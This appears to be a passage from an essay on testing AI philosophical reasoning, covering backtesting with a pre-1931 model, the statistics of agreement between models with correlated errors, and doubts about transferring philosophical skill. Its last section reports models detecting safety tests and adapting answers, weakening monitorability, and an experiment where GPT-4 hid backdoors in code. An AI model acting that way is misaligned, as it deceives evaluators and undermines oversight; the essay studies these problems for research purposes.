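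Researchers have started to build models of this kind. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that learned only from text published before 1931. They propose asking such models to come up with later inventions and ideas, including a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a smaller model, with 3.29 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900, then trained it further on physics. When The Decoder reported on talkie, it was still an open question whether any such model could anticipate major discoveries.

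Nobody seems to have published a similar test for philosophy, but one would be fairly easy to design. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In a similar case to his, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She believes the correct time, and for a good reason, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know it. Researchers could give talkie this definition of knowledge and ask for the five strongest objections to it, with the number limited because a model that produced 500 might include the right one by accident. They could do this for perhaps 40 definitions and theories, half of which later met an objection that most experts accepted. Philosophers could then grade the results without knowing which half each came from.

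A second version would test whether the model can judge objections rather than invent them. The model would see the stopped-clock case next to a bad objection and have to say which is stronger. This is closer to what people need from an AI that helps them judge arguments.

Backtesting has four weaknesses. The first is leakage. besthub.dev's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* explains that reprints, later annotations and notes from digitisation introduced newer information into talkie's training text, so it could name Roosevelt as president in 1936. The developers' filter caught only some of this. In philosophy, early versions of an idea are also a problem. Bertrand Russell's 1912 book had already described a true belief that wasn't knowledge, so a model that produced Gettier's objection might have been repeating Russell.

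Second, there are few independent tests. Shulman points out that developers who adjust a model to predict quantum mechanics correctly also give it a hint about nuclear weapons. Objections to related theories of knowledge would overlap in the same way.

Third, the models are weak. The Decoder reports an early estimate that the developers could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2022. A backtest of such a model would reveal little about a system as capable as Fable 5, which must have learned about Gettier in training. Current models could try to find objections to papers that appeared after their own cutoff dates, but philosophers may take years to agree on which objections succeed.

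The last weakness would remain even if researchers fixed the others. Backtesting can only use questions on which arguments eventually brought philosophers to agree, such as whether Gettier's objection succeeds. These are probably easier than questions that are still open, such as Newcomb's problem. Experts can also accept an argument because it is fashionable, so a model could score well by predicting fashions.

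### What agreement is worth

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several methods and trusting the answers they agree on. This helps less if the methods make the same mistakes.

Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are independent. Both are right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they agree on 58% of questions. When they agree, they are right 49/58 = 84% of the time. If they instead always make the same errors, they agree on every question but are still right only 70% of the time, so consulting the second system adds nothing.

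Most real cases are in between. If r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that they are right when they agree is

(0.49 + 0.21r) / (0.58 + 0.42r)

| Correlation between errors | They agree | They are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

If systems are each right 70% of the time, then the more often they agree, the less evidence their agreement provides that an answer is right. When a user asks two chatbots twenty philosophical questions and gets the same answer to nineteen, the most likely explanation is that the chatbots have a lot in common, so the agreement gives the user little reason to feel reassured.

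Language models probably share many of their errors. Companies train them on similar collections of books, papers and web pages, which include much the same literature on Newcomb's problem. If a tempting mistake is common in that literature, the models will all tend to repeat it. Companies also reward models for answers that people like, and people tend to like the same things. Shulman's plan might give two copies of one model different constitutions, which would change how they reason, but both copies would still have been trained on the same texts.

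Agreement can even make an answer less likely to be right. If each system is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31% of the time when they agree. Researchers can rule this out on factual questions by checking the answers, but nobody knows whether the systems are right more than half the time on philosophical questions.

Researchers can at least measure shared errors on questions with known answers. If two models made independent mistakes on four-option questions and chose evenly among the wrong options, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time when both were wrong. If they did so 80% of the time, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that their answer was right. DTBench is now too easy for this test, because a model that makes only eight mistakes leaves too few to compare. Even with a harder benchmark,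 the correlation might differ on open questions.

Agreement between models trained on different text would be better evidence. Newcomb's problem first appeared in print in 1969, so the training text of a model like talkie doesn't mention it. If a capable model trained only on older text reached the same answer as a modern one, their agreement couldn't come from the modern debate. According to The Decoder, the talkie team also plans to add languages other than English, which might eventually allow comparisons between models trained on different philosophical traditions.

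### Do we know what to transfer?

Dai has a more basic doubt. He doubts that anyone understands philosophical reasoning well enough to know which parts of it an AI needs. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he divides this reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing in response to them in ways that affect how people propose and evaluate ideas later.

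The smoking lesion illustrates all three. Somebody had to invent the case, and others had to judge how much it damaged evidential decision theory. Afterwards, decision theorists began to check every new theory against cases in which an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. Published papers record the case and the replies, but not the change in what their readers notice.

The LMCA score in the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures only evaluation, although researchers can also use the dataset to test how well models propose new arguments. Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident in the tempting approach of training a model to evaluate arguments and then searching for the ones it rates highest, although it might work. Good examples of people proposing new ideas are scarce, and no training data directly shows how thinkers change. A model that learned only to evaluate might also keep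 its standards fixed. For example, a model trained to evaluate definitions as philosophers did in 1950 might have kept rating "justified true belief" as a good definition of knowledge.

A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and comparing them with each other and with examples of human reasoning kept out of their training. If they kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought to test. He would prefer that people either understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics and science, or give a group of the best thinkers a safe place to work without time pressure.

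One could object that this sets the bar too high, since human philosophers can't fully explain how they reason either, and they still train students, mostly by example and criticism. Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI could plausibly copy whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. But students have the same kind of brain as their teachers, which is a reason to expect them to approach new problems in a similar way. A language model may behave like its teachers on familiar problems and quite differently on new ones.

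It is also unclear how closely skill in philosophy is related to other skills. Intelligence and care help with both philosophy and technical work, which supports Shulman's plan. Dai responds that many cryptographers are highly intelligent and careful but not particularly good philosophers. Newer and larger AI models generally rate arguments better, but the long chains of reasoning that improved their mathematics barely helped with this. The evidence suggests that some abilities transfer to philosophy and others don't, but nobody yet knows which ones don't.

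### Models that notice the test

All these plans assume that a model behaves the same way on test questions as on real ones. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring models in ordinary use may not make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour.

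OpenAI's finding concerns safety tests, and a model that detects a test doesn't necessarily change its answers. But the problem could be worse for philosophy, because the wording of a question often indicates whether anyone can mark the answer. People can mark answers to "What does evidential decision theory recommend here?" but not to "Which box should I take?" A model could have learned to reason carefully about the first kind of question and to please the user on the second. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training may have rewarded accuracy where people could check it and agreeableness where they couldn't.

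Researchers can make tests harder to tell apart from ordinary use. They could hide a planted flaw in an ordinary conversation about free will, or split a consistency test across two conversations that look like those of real users. If the model did as well on these hidden tests as on announced ones, that would be some reassurance about how it treats open questions.

Shulman's fourth step offers another defence, because rules that stop a model from getting a falsehood through should also work on a model that tries less hard when it thinks nobody is checking. Shulman cites an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in computer programs. The researchers' procedures for getting correct programs without letting a backdoor through made some progress but weren't perfect. They could measure this because anyone who knows where a backdoor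 is can check whether it got through. To run the same experiment on arguments about Newcomb's problem, researchers would have to tell the model which false step to defend, and the results would cover only the kinds of false step they had thought of.
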